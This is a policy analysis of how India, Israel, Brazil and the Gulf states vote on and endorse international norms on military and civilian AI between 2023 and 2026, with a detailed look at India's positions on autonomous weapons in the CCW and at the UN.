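# Middle Powers That Opt Out of International AI Safety Norms

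## The rules, the forums and what counts as opting out

Since 2023 governments have agreed on a growing number of international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), most of them voluntary. Some cover weapons and other military uses, and the rest cover civilian AI, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Diplomats call such rules norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave, whether or not they are written into law. Most governments have backed at least some of them. India, Israel, Brazil and the Arab states of the Gulf have each stayed outside some but not all. India, Israel, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the first summit declaration on civilian AI, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and all five belong to the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons.

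A middle power ranks below the great powers (here the United States, China and Russia) but has enough weight to shape or obstruct international rules. There is no agreed list. Some scholars define middle powers by capability, such as the size of their economy or army, while others define them by conduct and reserve the term for states like Canada that work through coalitions and institutions.

India fits neither test well. It has the world's largest population, nuclear weapons and one of the largest economies. It wants a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and its officials call it a "leading power". These facts suggest that "middle power" understates its position. The case for keeping the label is that India trails the United States and China by a long way in frontier AI and cannot decide alone whether a global rule succeeds. The term does not imply reluctance about rules, since the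 Netherlands and South Korea, which started one of the main initiatives on military AI, are also middle powers.

| Forum or instrument | Who may join | Does it bind? | How states adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | The convention's 128 parties; others may attend | Only if the talks produce a protocol, and then only the states that join it | Consensus |
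| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI | All 193 UN members | No | Majority vote |
| Declarations of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | States attending the summits | No | Each state endorses or does not |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | Any state | No | Each state endorses or does not |
| AI summit declarations, from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026 | States the host invites | No | Each state endorses or does not |
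| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | Companies | No | Each company signs or does not |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft it; others by later invitation | Yes, after ratification | Signature, then ratification |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | Forty experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | No | The General Assembly created both without a vote |

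### The norms on weapons

The CCW, which dates from 1980, aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains mostly procedure, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The bans are in five attached protocols, on weapons such as landmines, incendiaries and blinding lasers, and any party may propose another. States choose which protocols to join, so partial acceptance is normal. In mid-2023 the convention had 126 parties, but only 97 had accepted the protocol on unexploded munitions.

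An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The CCW parties held informal meetings on them from 2014 to 2016 and then, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. Despite its name, the group includes every party to the convention. Its main product is a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which contains a working description of these weapons. The members accepted its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part has consensus until the whole text does. In September 2026 they agreed on a text, though Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called it heavily watered down.

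Governments in the drafting talks disagree about international humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Russia holds that this law already governs autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), most participating governments reply that it was not written with automated targeting in mind.

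The General Assembly takes up the same subject in New York. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes again in December. The two counts can differ a little. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists both for each text, and a resolution on a nuclear-free Middle East gained two yes votes between the committee vote and the Assembly vote.

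The UN General Assembly has so far referred work on autonomous weapons back to the CCW parties in Geneva. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), members called on the parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the First Committee went further and called for moving to negotiations. The Assembly also votes on military AI more broadly, and since 2025 this has included AI in nuclear weapons command systems.

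Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea launched the REAIM summits, each of which produced a voluntary document: a "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023, a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024 and "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña in 2026. Support has fallen since the Seoul text, which more than 60 states endorsed. Three weeks after the A Coruña summit, only 40 of the 85 states that attended had endorsed its text, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The United States unveiled its own Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit in 2023. It lists good practices such as legal review of new weapons, proper training of operators and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration is separate from the REAIM texts and has its own list of endorsers.

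### The norms on civilian AI

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to study the risks together. Later hosts widened the agenda. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 covers access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth as well as trustworthy systems, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes all of it as voluntary. Its 91 endorsers include international organisations as well as states. A government can endorse a text this broad without taking a position on frontier risk.

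Companies made more specific promises at Seoul in 2024, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Two of the first sixteen signatories, G42 and the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute, came from the United Arab Emirates. A country's developers can therefore accept a norm that its government cannot join.

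The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the one binding treaty in this group for signature in September 2024. Its parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but national defence falls outside its scope. Israel helped draft it and signed on the first day. The absence of India, Brazil and the Gulf states is not a refusal, because they took no part in the drafting and can join only once the treaty is in force and the existing parties agree to invite them.

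In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to summarise evidence on AI for governments and a yearly dialogue in which governments discuss AI. Neither covers military AI. The two bodies give states little to opt out of beyond the discussion itself.

### Why one state can block in Geneva but not in New York

Consensus in the CCW means that no party objects to a text, even if some do not favour it. If 127 of the 128 parties want to negotiate a treaty and one objects, the negotiation does not start. The rule also applies to procedure. In November 2023, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the parties could not agree even to confirm their own rules of procedure.

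The clearest recent case is the review conference of November 2026, the five-yearly meeting at which the parties decide what to do next. Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, followed the text through its last days. It began as a proposal, backed by a clear majority, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol" and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the verb "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

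The expert group was left with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that the Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward. It is a small step from the group's earlier instructions. The parties asked for "possible measures" in 2022, "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023, and the instrument itself in 2026. They have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding.

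The parties banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, before any army had used them. But they have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

In the General Assembly, a state can vote against a resolution but cannot block it alone. Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that on 29 October 2026 the First Committee adopted its autonomous weapons resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. The resolution creates no legal duty. A majority can also adopt a treaty, as it did in April 2013 with the Arms Trade Treaty, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the same text at a conference that worked by consensus. But a treaty binds only the states that join it.

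A dissenting state can stop other states from starting negotiations in Geneva, but in New York it can only stay out of them. This is why the campaign Stop Killer Robots wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

Deciding by consensus also hides refusals. The decisive bargaining in November 2026 took place behind closed doors, and a Swiss press report that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* names the United States as an opponent "among others". A middle power that shared the American or Russian objection did not need to voice it. Votes in New York are recorded, so they are better evidence of where such states stand.

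### Five ways of staying outside

Voting no is the most visible way to opt out. Israel did so on 29 October 2026, along with the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. A no vote shows that a government objects to something in the text and will accept diplomatic consequences for saying so, but not what it objects to. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation opposed one of the 2025 resolutions on military AI because it feared a path towards "a global governance regime", which is an objection to international control in general rather than to any particular limit. The vote also doesn't show whether a state builds or uses autonomous weapons, which has to be judged from what its forces buy, field and export. This is equally true of the 163 states that voted yes, since the resolution is not binding.

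An abstention is harder to interpret. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained in November 2023, when the First Committee first voted on autonomous weapons. The UN does not count abstainers as voting, so this did not affect the result. A delegation may abstain because it finds a text too strong or too weak, or because it does not want to offend an ally on either side. Sometimes a government gives its reason in an explanation of vote, a short official statement. Without one, an abstention shows little more than that the government was not persuaded. The difference between abstaining and voting no can also be small. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either abstained or voted no on the 2025 resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

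Some states object to the forum instead of, or as well as, the subject. India voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and argued that the CCW was the right forum. This argument is reasonable, because the CCW has the legal machinery and includes the main military powers. The CCW is also the one forum where India holds a veto, and the vote alone doesn't show how much each motive mattered. What a state proposes, accepts and resists in its preferred forum is much better evidence of its motives.

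Not signing is the weakest evidence of the five, because a government may have many innocent reasons for it, such as disliking the sponsor, thinking the text too soft, or still consulting its ministries. Brazil has not endorsed the US-led Political Declaration. Yet in November 2026 it was one of seven states leading the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST, so its missing signature cannot mean that it wants fewer rules. When more than half the states at a summit do not endorse its document, as at A Coruña, a missing endorsement is little evidence about any particular country.

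The last way to opt out is to sign and then not act. Egypt signed the CCW in 1981 but has never ratified it, so the protocols do not bind it, and it attended the 2023 meeting as a signatory, not a party. Løvold reported that in October 2026 it nevertheless told the First Committee that negotiations on autonomous weapons should finish within a fixed time. This gap is easy to find with a treaty, because ratification is public record. Most voluntary declarations are too vague for an observer to check whether a signatory has kept its word. The Seoul company commitments are an exception, since an observer can check whether a company has published its risk thresholds.

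## How these states voted and what they signed, 2023 to 2026

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In 2025 it also voted on military AI in general and on AI in nuclear command systems. The table shows those votes and which states endorsed the 2026 REAIM text. It includes Türkiye, Pakistan and South Korea for comparison because they are also middle powers with large armed forces.

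| State | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 | REAIM text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Abstained | Presumed yes | Presumed yes | Abstained | Not endorsed |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No | No | No | Not endorsed |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Presumed yes | Co-sponsor | Yes, co-sponsor | Not endorsed |
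| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Not endorsed |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Abstained | Yes | Presumed yes | Yes or absent | Yes | Not endorsed |
| Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar | Yes | Yes | Presumed yes | Presumed yes | Yes | Not endorsed |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Co-sponsor | Abstained | Endorsed |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Presumed yes | Co-sponsor | Abstained | Endorsed |
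| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Presumed yes | Lead sponsor | Abstained | Endorsed |

For the 2025 votes on autonomous weapons and military AI, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists only the states that voted no or abstained, and 16 members did not vote. "Presumed yes" marks a state in neither group, which probably voted in favour but could have been absent. The UAE's entry on military AI is the least certain, because the UAE took no part in at least the first eight votes that the First Committee held on individual paragraphs of that text. The nuclear column gives the committee vote, for which the UN published every state's choice.

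### Autonomous weapons

On 22 December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In the roll call, India voted no, along with Russia, Belarus and Mali. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Türkiye abstained, as did China, Iran and North Korea. The United States voted yes. Of the states in the table, India began furthest from the majority.

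In 2024 the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. India moved from no to abstention and the UAE from abstention to yes, while Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not change their votes. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* describes the 2024 text as affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons and that no one may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Those points restate existing law, so the states that abstained were probably objecting to something else in the text, or to where it might lead. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained, though all six had voted yes in 2023. All but Romania border Russia. Of the six, only Poland was still abstaining by 2025.

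In the 2025 vote, which passed 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, Israel moved from abstention to no and the United States from yes to no. India was no longer among the states voting no or abstaining, although the new text pointed towards negotiations. It is unlikely to have missed the vote, since Reaching Critical Will records that it explained its vote in committee a few weeks earlier. Israel also explained its vote, but Saudi Arabia, which has abstained every year, is not listed as having done so.

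Yes votes rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, but the number of members that did not vote fell from 26 to 9, so the increase does not necessarily show broader support. Among states that voted or abstained, support was 91 per cent in 2023, 90 per cent in 2024 and 93 per cent in 2025. Between 13 and 18 states voted no or abstained each year.

The 2026 committee vote is best compared with the 2025 committee vote, because turnout is often higher in the full Assembly. In November 2025 the First Committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Support was 92 per cent both times, even though the 2026 text was stronger. India, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were not among the five states that voted no in 2026, but the totals do not show whether they voted yes or abstained.

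### Military AI and nuclear command

The 2025 resolution on military AI required little of governments. It arranged informal exchanges in Geneva where they could discuss a report by the UN Secretary-General. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the REAIM summits, led the resolution, and Brazil, Pakistan and Türkiye were among the co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel, the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, and Saudi Arabia was among those that abstained.

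UN committees can adopt a text without a vote if no state requests one. The United States, Russia, Iran and Israel requested votes on this text, according to Reaching Critical Will. The requests covered single paragraphs as well as the whole text, so the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) includes votes on individual paragraphs as well as the final count. Of the first eight paragraphs on which the committee voted separately, India supported six and abstained on two, both of which only the United States opposed. Israel supported two and abstained on six, so Israel's objection must have been to a later paragraph, some of which drew three or four no votes, or to the resolution as a whole. Saudi Arabia abstained on all eight, including two that no state opposed, which suggests that it wanted to stay out of the process altogether.

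The same states split differently on Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Israel again voted no, this time joined by France and the United Kingdom. India abstained in the committee, as did China, Pakistan, Türkiye, South Korea, Japan, Germany and most other NATO members.

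Brazil co-sponsored the nuclear text, and all six Gulf states voted for it. It is the only one of the three 2025 texts that Saudi Arabia supported. None of these seven states has nuclear weapons, so meeting the demand required no change from them. Their votes are weaker evidence of their willingness to accept limits than India's abstention is of India's.

### The REAIM endorsements

Endorsements of the REAIM documents have fallen by at least a quarter since the Seoul summit of 2024. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing states, including a few that endorsed late. That is a little over half the number of states that attended. The United States endorsed the Seoul text but is not on the list.

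India, Israel, Brazil and all six Gulf states are also missing from the list. India had not endorsed the 2023 or 2024 texts either. Pakistan, Türkiye and South Korea did sign, so neither a large army nor regional tensions rule out signing.

Of the 45 endorsers, 28 are European, not counting Türkiye, Georgia and Armenia. Morocco is the only Arab endorser, and Chile, Ecuador and Panama are the only Latin American ones, so the Gulf states and Brazil are typical of their regions in not endorsing. Poland and the three Baltic states, all members of NATO and the European Union, did not endorse either.

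### The Geneva review conference of November 2026

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had accepted the expert group's September text, which defines these weapons, before the review conference. Those countries are all the parties to the convention, so India, Israel, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all allowed the definition to pass. The conference still had to make the harder decision about how to use it.

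On the opening day, 16 November, Russia blocked adoption of the conference's agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The observer in question was the European Union. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. In his view, this kept the conference from doing its main job of reviewing the convention.

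Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. "Open to" is a generous category, but even a much lower count would leave a large group in favour.

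The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia holds that existing law is enough, and has also argued in the expert group that any outcome must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The group has a two-year mandate to draft a text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The parties will decide on the legal form only when the drafting ends.

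*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might see it less favorably. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate.

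The positions of the other holdouts are harder to establish. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), a brief item on a small AI news site, lists Israel with Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty. This is consistent with Israel's no vote in New York three weeks earlier. The Associated Press and JURIST name Russia and the United States as opponents and do not mention India or any Gulf state. That omission proves little, because under the consensus rule a state can oppose a treaty without objecting if others have already blocked it.

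Some governments that vote yes in New York may also have welcomed the outcome. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short summary of a *Guardian* report, states that the United Kingdom, France and Germany also resisted being bound. All three voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and endorsed the A Coruña text. If the summary is accurate, a state can consistently support voluntary texts and still oppose a treaty, while Brazil has the reverse record.

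### Civilian AI

The same states have signed civilian AI statements more often than they have refused. India, Israel, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Türkiye and South Korea signed at Bletchley in 2023, and all except Brazil are listed in the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024. India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, and India, Brazil, the UAE and South Korea were among the 58 countries on the list of signatories published at its close. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Pakistan were not on the list, but neither were the United States and the United Kingdom. India hosted the 2026 summit in New Delhi.

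These lists are a poor guide to which states accept limits on AI. The hosts chose whom to invite, so the absence of Pakistan and the smaller Gulf states from the Bletchley list is not evidence of their views. The statements also had different subjects. The Paris statement was mostly about open, inclusive and sustainable AI, a wider agenda than Bletchley's, so Israel's missing signature from Paris and Brazil's from Seoul concern different things.

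A November 2026 vote shows how much the usual line-up can change with a different sponsor. Russia introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss the use of civilian AI in development, and covered support for the new scientific panel and the global dialogue. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

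The no votes included Japan, Norway and Switzerland, all strong supporters of rules on military AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue. EconoTimes does not report how India, Israel, Brazil or the Gulf states voted. A no vote on this draft does not show that a state is hostile to AI governance, since many of the governments that have done most to build it also voted no.

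### What each state stays outside

Israel has the most consistent record of refusal on military questions. It voted no on all three of the 2025 texts, and only four other states did the same: the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi. But Israel signed at Bletchley and Seoul, so it does not refuse every discussion of AI risk.

In 2023, India was one of four states to vote against the resolution on autonomous weapons, but by 2025 it had dropped its opposition. It still has not endorsed the REAIM texts, and it abstains in votes on nuclear command.

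The Gulf states do not vote as a bloc. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar supported the autonomous weapons resolution from the start and the UAE joined them in 2024, while Saudi Arabia has abstained each time. Türkiye has also abstained each time, but it co-sponsored the military AI resolution and endorsed the A Coruña text. Whether Türkiye counts as a holdout or a supporter therefore depends on whether one looks at the autonomous weapons votes or at REAIM.

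Brazil has not opposed or abstained on any of these resolutions, and it co-sponsored two of them. One was the military AI resolution that REAIM's founders wrote, though Brazil is not on REAIM's own list. Mexico and New Zealand, two of its partners in the push for a binding protocol, are not on that list either. The A Coruña text is the only document in the table that none of India, Israel, Brazil and the Gulf states has joined, and it is the one that the most other governments declined.

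## India: rules by consensus, with room for military need

India voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, abstained on one in 2024 and voted for one in 2025, but its stated reasons barely changed. Its delegation explains its vote in the First Committee each year, and the three statements repeat some sentences almost word for word. Comparing them with the three resolutions shows how much of the shift came from changes in India's position and how much from the drafting states' changes to the text.

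### The case for the CCW

India mainly argues that autonomous weapons belong in the CCW, where states can balance military necessity against humanitarian aims. In international humanitarian law, military necessity allows an army to do whatever it must to defeat its enemy, unless the law forbids it. States usually invoke it in debates about new weapons to argue that a rule should leave them the means they consider essential for defence. India's preferred model is the CCW's protocol on landmines, which regulates the weapon without banning it. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN praised that protocol in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2025) for taking account of the defence needs of states, especially those with long borders.

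India's argument for consensus is stronger than these short statements suggest. Limits on autonomous weapons matter most for the states that can build them, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel all belong to the CCW. A treaty they refused to join would mainly bind governments with no plans to build such weapons, while even a weaker rule could change what the largest armies buy and use if these states accepted it. Consensus also lets a state discuss limits in detail without fearing that a majority will adopt a text it opposes.

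India wants states to agree first on definitions and on what characterises these weapons, and to leave open, for now, whether the result should be a treaty or something softer. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the CCW parties' 2023 instructions to their expert group, which were to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". India's 2025 statement uses the same phrase, so India is asking other parties to keep to terms they accepted. India has also put effort into the forum. Its ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, when the group agreed most of its guiding principles.

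India calls the expert group's work "comprehensive and inclusive", but more than 60 UN members are not parties to the CCW. They may attend the talks but have no say in whether there is consensus. Indonesia and Argentina both raised this point when they explained their yes votes in 2023.

The other problem is that a government can prefer the CCW and still vote for the resolution. In United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the official record of the first vote, the United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea all describe the CCW as the best or central forum, and all five voted yes. South Africa doubted that the UN should pay for a new report by the Secretary-General while the Geneva talks continued, so it abstained on the paragraph requesting the report but supported the resolution as a whole. India could have done the same, so its no vote needs some further explanation.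 The votes on individual paragraphs provide part of it.

### What changed in the resolutions

In 2023 the First Committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the draft resolution. India supported one, abstained on seven and opposed three. The three it opposed were all in the preamble, the opening part of a resolution, which does not call for action. India abstained on every operative paragraph, including the request for the report, while Russia voted against two of them. By this measure, India objected more to how the resolution described the problem than to what it called for.

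India cast the only no vote on two of the three preamble paragraphs, and Russia, China and Israel abstained on both. One affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside the UN Charter and humanitarian law. The other expressed concern about the weapons' effect on "global security and regional and international stability", a phrase CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes from the final text. India's delegate singled out regional stability, saying there was no agreement on the idea, "let alone consensus".

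The word "regional" matters to India because of Pakistan and China. Pakistan has long promoted regional arms control at the UN. India rejects that approach because a South Asian arrangement would pair it with Pakistan and leave out China, the stronger of its two rivals. A passing reference to regional stability in a text about weapons could later help Pakistan argue for regional arms control.

The 2024 draft came no closer to India's wishes on these points. According to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, it kept the phrase about regional stability and added international criminal law to the list of laws that apply. The resolution also led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, the kind of parallel process that India had opposed. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to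 the UN reported voting against both preamble paragraphs and abstaining on two operative ones because of the duplication. Yet India abstained on the whole text instead of opposing it. It therefore took this first step without concessions on these points, and it gave no reason in its statement.

In 2025 the sponsors made concessions. The table sets the wording beside India's votes in the committee.

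| Point that India raised | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on stability | "Global security and regional and international stability" | Same phrase | "International peace and security" |
| Law said to apply, besides the UN Charter and humanitarian law | Human rights law | Human rights law and international criminal law | Human rights law |
| New work that the resolution ordered in New York | Report by the Secretary-General | Informal consultations | None |
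| India's vote on the stability paragraph | No | No | No objection stated |
| India's vote on the law paragraph | No | No | Abstained |
| India's vote on the whole resolution | No | Abstained | Yes |

The sponsors removed the references to regional stability and criminal law. They ordered no new reports or meetings, and the text that the UN General Assembly adopted places the problem "in the context of the objectives and purpose" of the CCW. In its statement, India confirms that it voted yes in the committee and thanks the co-sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns.

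India also made concessions. In 2023 it had asked for an emphasis on the word "lethal", but the 2025 resolution mostly refers to "autonomous weapons systems" without it. The resolution also notes the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument, and itself points towards future negotiations. India risked little by accepting this language on negotiations, although it looks like the largest concession, because the negotiations would take place in the CCW, where India can block them.

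### The human rights paragraph

India still did not accept the paragraph on human rights law in 2025, though it abstained instead of voting no. It argues that human rights law falls outside the First Committee's subject matter. India also applies this reasoning beyond autonomous weapons. In both 2024 and 2025 it abstained on a paragraph of the Arms Trade Treaty resolution because an extract in it dealt with matters outside the committee's remit. Iran raised the same objection to human rights law in 2023 and said it applied to every First Committee text.

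But this is an argument about committees, and India's statements do not make clear whether it thinks human rights law applies to these weapons at all. Humanitarian law governs armed conflict and allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters. Human rights law also governs the police and border forces in peacetime, and it lets them use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. A state that used armed autonomous systems to guard a border or fight a low-level insurgency would face much tighter limits if human rights law applied. India has disputed borders and has fought several insurgencies, so it has an interest in the answer, though it does not mention that interest in its explanations of vote.

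### Autumn 2026

India may have abstained on the stronger resolution of October 2026, but it did not vote against it, so it did not return to its 2023 position.

A more informative vote came four days later, on 2 November, when the First Committee approved a draft by Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms by 180 votes to 2. India and Israel cast the two no votes, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Anmol Sher Bedi, an Indian diplomat, told the committee that conventional arms control was a global matter that states should not pursue mainly through regional frameworks. The draft asked the UN Disarmament Commission to write principles for regional agreements. Bedi pointed out that the commission had already agreed on three such texts, in 1993, 1999 and 2017, and suggested that another round would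 only keep the UN's disarmament bodies busy.

India was willing to stand almost alone on this, which suggests that the sponsors removing the word "regional" in 2025 mattered a good deal to its yes vote on autonomous weapons. That willingness also makes it less likely that India softened its vote in 2024 merely to avoid voting with Belarus, North Korea and Russia, the only states that voted no that year.

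The CCW review conference later that month ended close to India's stated position. The parties kept the subject in Geneva, kept the consensus rule and left the legal form open. The conference president, Julien Thöni, says in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the next two years should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may use under regulation. At the start of the week, Deen reported, António Guterres had urged the parties to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia and the United States took the blame for the outcome, so India got what it wanted without visible diplomatic damage.

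### Does consensus mean delay?

Supporters of a treaty say that the consensus method India defends mainly produces delay. After the review conference, Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using such technology on the battlefield and that waiting for binding rules put civilians at risk. Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. In 2023, Egypt told the First Committee that the Geneva group had achieved very little because some states believed they could keep their dominance in the technology and therefore resisted any fair legal regime.

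The timetable supports the critics. The expert group first met in 2017 but did not agree on a text defining these weapons until September 2026. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that were by then ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. In a forum that decided by majority, those states could have pressed for talks to begin.

In its explanations of vote, India replies that the group has done substantial work and that states should build on it. India argues that bringing in contested ideas would be "counterproductive" and that parallel processes waste effort and money. This argument has some merit. The group did reach a common definition, and the states that accepted it include those with the most advanced weapons, which a treaty negotiated elsewhere might not have achieved. A definition that Russia and the United States accept is more useful than one they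 ignore, even if the bargaining weakened it.

The same success removes one of India's reasons for caution. In 2023 and 2024 India asked for common understandings "particularly on definitions" before states went further, and it can no longer argue that the basic terms are missing. When the group finishes its work in 2028, India will have to say whether it wants a binding protocol. If it still resists one, its military needs will probably be the reason.

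### Drones, borders and India's own military rules

India's military needs are considerable. It has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, and a clash with Chinese troops in June 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers. On 7 May 2025 India struck sites in Pakistan in response to an attack that had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and four days of fighting followed. Both sides used drones on a larger scale than in their earlier conflicts. India's government said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night.

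India attacked Pakistani air-defence sites with loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. Pakistan identified some of them as Harops, an Israeli-made model that can home in on a radar's signal by itself or be guided by an operator, who can call off the attack. Whether a rule on autonomous weapons would cover such a munition depends on how the rule defines autonomy, and perhaps on which mode the crew has chosen. India therefore has a practical reason to care about definitions. The fighting did not harden its position at the UN, where it cast its first yes vote six months later.

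Pakistan shares the border with India but supports a treaty. In 2023 it voted for the resolution and called for a new CCW protocol containing prohibitions and regulations. Pakistan does not support all weapons bans, and it told the same meeting that landmines were integral to its defence because no natural obstacle protects its long borders, an argument close to India's own. A dangerous neighbourhood therefore does not by itself make a state oppose a treaty. India may oppose one because its larger economy and defence budget give it more to gain from unrestricted competition in military technology.

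At home, India has built institutions for military AI but few public limits on it. In 2019 it set up a Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, and a Defence AI Project Agency to steer and fund projects. In October 2024 the armed forces launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. It gives developers and evaluators five principles against which to assess a system:

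- reliability and robustness
- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

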